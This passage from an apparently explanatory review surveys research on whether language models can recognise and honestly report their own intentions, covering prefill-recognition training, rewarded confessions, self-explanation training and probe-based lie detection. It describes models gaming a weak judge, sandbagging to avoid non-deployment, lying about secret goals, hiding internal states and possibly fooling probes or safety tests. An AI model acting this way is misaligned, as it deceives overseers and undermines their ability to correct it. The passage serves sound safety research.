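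All three methods widened the recognition gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B's gap rose from 20.7 points to between 63 and 67. Most of the change came from free replies, where the share it claimed rose from 40% to between 71% and 80%. The share of altered replies it claimed fell from 19% to between 4% and 16%.

The improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. Llama-3.1-8B's gap on that question fell from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3, and Gemma-3-12B's also shrank. Training had improved the models' answers to one question without making them better in general at identifying their own text.

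The training data may explain this. The free replies were mostly refusals, and the inserted openings complied with harmful requests. A model could therefore answer correctly nearly every time by checking whether the reply was a refusal, without consulting any stored intention. Harmless insertions in the training data would have made this shortcut less useful.

The training also made most of the models easier to attack. In Gemma-3-27B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded with an inserted opening rose from about 40% to between 66% and 68%. In Llama-3.1-8B, this share fell when measured by the main safety classifier but rose slightly when measured by a larger one, which also showed increases in nearly every other case.

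This is surprising, because the researchers trained only the answer to the follow-up question and never the harmful text itself. They attribute it to the network using the same weights at every position. The model has to process the inserted text to answer the question, and adjusting the weights for that purpose also changes how it continues such text. Recognition and refusal are also closely linked in these models, so training one may weaken the other. Neither explanation has been tested directly. As a control, researchers could train on the same transcripts with an unrelated question at the end, to see whether the extra training alone weakens refusals.

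Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a separate system to screen a model's outputs wherever harm is possible, instead of relying on the model to flag them.

### Rewarding confessions

Another approach is to reward a model for admitting what it did wrong. In a method OpenAI introduced in 2025, the model gives its answer and then writes a separate confession, which earns reward only for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and still keep the reward from its original misbehaviour.

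The argument is that the truth is usually the easiest thing to convince a judge of. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a cheat passes 50% of the time. Training on the task then favours cheating. But in the confession, the model can point to the cheat, which the judge can easily verify. If the judge accepts a denial half the time and an admission more often, training favours the admission.

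In one experiment, a model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the sentence's length, which fooled the judge, a weaker model that was bad at counting. The judge became less accurate at grading the task during training. The same weak model also judged the first model's confessions, yet the accuracy of those confessions rose to nearly 100%.

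A model doesn't need to monitor its intentions to make a confession like this, since anyone can count the words in a sentence. Barak and colleagues point out that the model can attend to its earlier activations while confessing, including reasoning it never wrote down. They have not yet tested whether this helps. Comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's transcripts would test this.

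After training, the model was more likely to admit misbehaviour on new tests and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying it had done so to stay under the limit. The researchers consider these borderline cases, but the confessions left out the model's intention, which a reader couldn't learn from the answers.

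Confessions also failed more often when the model had been confused than when it had misbehaved deliberately. An unnoticed slip is closer to confusion, so rewarding candour would do little to reveal it unless the model could first detect it.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, show that making a model more willing to tell the truth can, by itself, greatly change what it reports about itself. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They then gave it longer tasks with a secret second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep that goal confidential. The original model denied having a secret goal every time they asked. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and when it had no secret goal, it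 falsely claimed to have one at most 1% of the time.

The secret goals were in the model's instructions, so the model could report them without access to its activations. The original model could read the same instructions but lied about them. After training, the model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before but admitted to them more often.

### Training models to explain themselves

Other researchers try to improve the access itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the results of interpretability experiments. For example, they took activations from "Rome is the capital of", placed them in "Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the model's next word changed from "France" to "Italy". They also trained the model to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would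 change its answer.

The table shows how often a prediction about Qwen3-8B was exactly right, including what the new answer would be.

| Model making the prediction | Changed activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The researchers conclude that a model has privileged access to its own computation. Singh and colleagues reply that the advantage comes from the architecture, because a model already works with its own kind of activations, while a different model must first learn to translate them. Another result in the same study supports this, since Llama-3-8B described the features of its close relative Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. This may not matter to a user who wants accurate explanations, but it weakens the case that the model is observing itself.

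Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model trained on fixed explanations of its past behaviour can still learn to describe its current behaviour, rather than that of an older version of itself. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, and its behaviour shifted slightly during training. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. This worked only when training also kept the behaviour close to the original. Changes to the activations that altered the model's answers tended to alter its explanations in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89), so the answers and explanations seem to share much of their processing.

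A report can still be accurate without depending on the state it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report internal values, such as how active a particular neuron had been at a particular word. With ordinary training, the reports closely matched the real values. The researchers then overwrote those values while the model was reading. The reports did not follow the new values at all for neurons in late layers at words well before the question. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other information, which the researchers call causal bypass.

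Including overwritten values in training and rewarding the model for reporting the new value largely fixed the problem. This also made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. The skill carried over to other positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers absent from training.

The same method could train a monitor. Researchers would change a model's stored intention without changing the text, then reward the model for claiming words that match the intention and disowning words that don't. The model couldn't succeed by judging only whether the text is harmful, because the text would stay the same. But an intention is much harder to locate and alter than the activity of one neuron, and the largest gains might apply only to the kinds of intention used in training.

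Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe habits it acquired in training. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had given a hidden behaviour and trained not to confess. With the add-on, 50 of them described the behaviour correctly at least some of the time. An automated investigator using the add-on identified the behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

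These reports concern lasting tendencies, not what a model was about to write at a given moment, and they can be incomplete or false. One test model had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in an automated scoring system. With the add-on, it revealed 16 of them, compared with 2 without it, but it never revealed the aim behind them. When the add-on was used on models that did not underperform on purpose, 15.8% of the reports still described them as doing so.

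### Lies contain no mismatch

A monitor that compares a model's text with what it planned to write could catch slips but not lies, because a lie matches the plan. If a model represents Paris as the capital of France but decides to mislead the user and writes "Lyon", then "Lyon" is both the planned word and the intended answer, so the monitor would detect no mismatch. It would also have missed GPT-4.1's denial that it had a secret goal, because the model meant to write that denial.

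The monitor could instead compare the text with the model's beliefs, which is the broadest sense of "intended output". It would then flag "Lyon", but also fiction, role play and quotations of other people's errors. To exclude those, it would have to work out whether the model was trying to mislead someone, which would make it a lie detector rather than a monitor for slips.

A record of intentions could still expose some lies about earlier behaviour. Suppose a model books an expensive flight on purpose and later says it was an accident. Both the booking and the excuse match what the model intended, so neither is a slip. But the record of the plan to book the flight contradicts the excuse. The monitor would be useful here because someone other than the model could consult that record.

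A model may also detect a mismatch and not report it. *Latent Introspection* found evidence of an injected concept in a model's late layers even though the model's output denied the injection. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites similar work by Ferrara, in which probes recovered information about an intervention although the model's reports were unreliable. Finding such information inside a model doesn't prove that the model noticed anything.

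Training a model to refuse requests seems to affect its reports about itself in two opposite ways. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B reported far more injected thoughts once they removed its refusal direction. When Nguyen and colleagues removed a refusal direction from the same model, it became slightly more willing to claim harmful text that someone else had begun. Refusal training may therefore suppress reports of injected thoughts that the model can detect. It may also lead the model to disown harmful text, which can look as if the model recognized that someone else began it.

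### Better access and concealment

Better access to its own states could also help a model deceive. Lindsey suggests that a model might recognise that its goals differ from those its developers intended, then hide the difference by reporting selectively or obscuring its internal states. Li and colleagues raise a similar concern, and add that accurate self-descriptions could lead people to trust a model too much.

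A model that recognises altered text could also undermine some safety tests. Developers sometimes insert a history of harmful actions into a model's turn to see whether it will continue them. Wang and colleagues point out that a model might stop because it recognises that it didn't write the history. The developers would then learn little about whether it would continue harmful actions it had begun itself.

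These risks exist whether or not anyone trains models to report honestly. Lindsey found the strongest signs of introspection in the most capable models he tested, and Anthropic hadn't trained any of them for his experiments, so the ability may improve even without honesty training. Rewarding candour would at least give a model some incentive to report what it detects. But a judge that sees only the confession and the transcript can't reward honesty about an intention that left no trace in either.

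The most promising approach is to check a model's reports against its activations. Lindsey expects that interpretability researchers may spend less time working out how models behave and more time building "lie detectors" for what models say about themselves. When a model makes a claim about a single word, the software that picks each token could compare that claim with the probabilities it already has.

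Detecting longer plans requires a probe, which may respond to something that accompanies the plan rather than to the plan itself. Researchers can test for this as Tang and colleagues did, by changing the internal state and seeing whether the report changes with it. They would also need to keep some probes out of training, because a model rewarded when its reports agree with a probe could learn to shift the activations that the probe reads instead of making its reports more honest.
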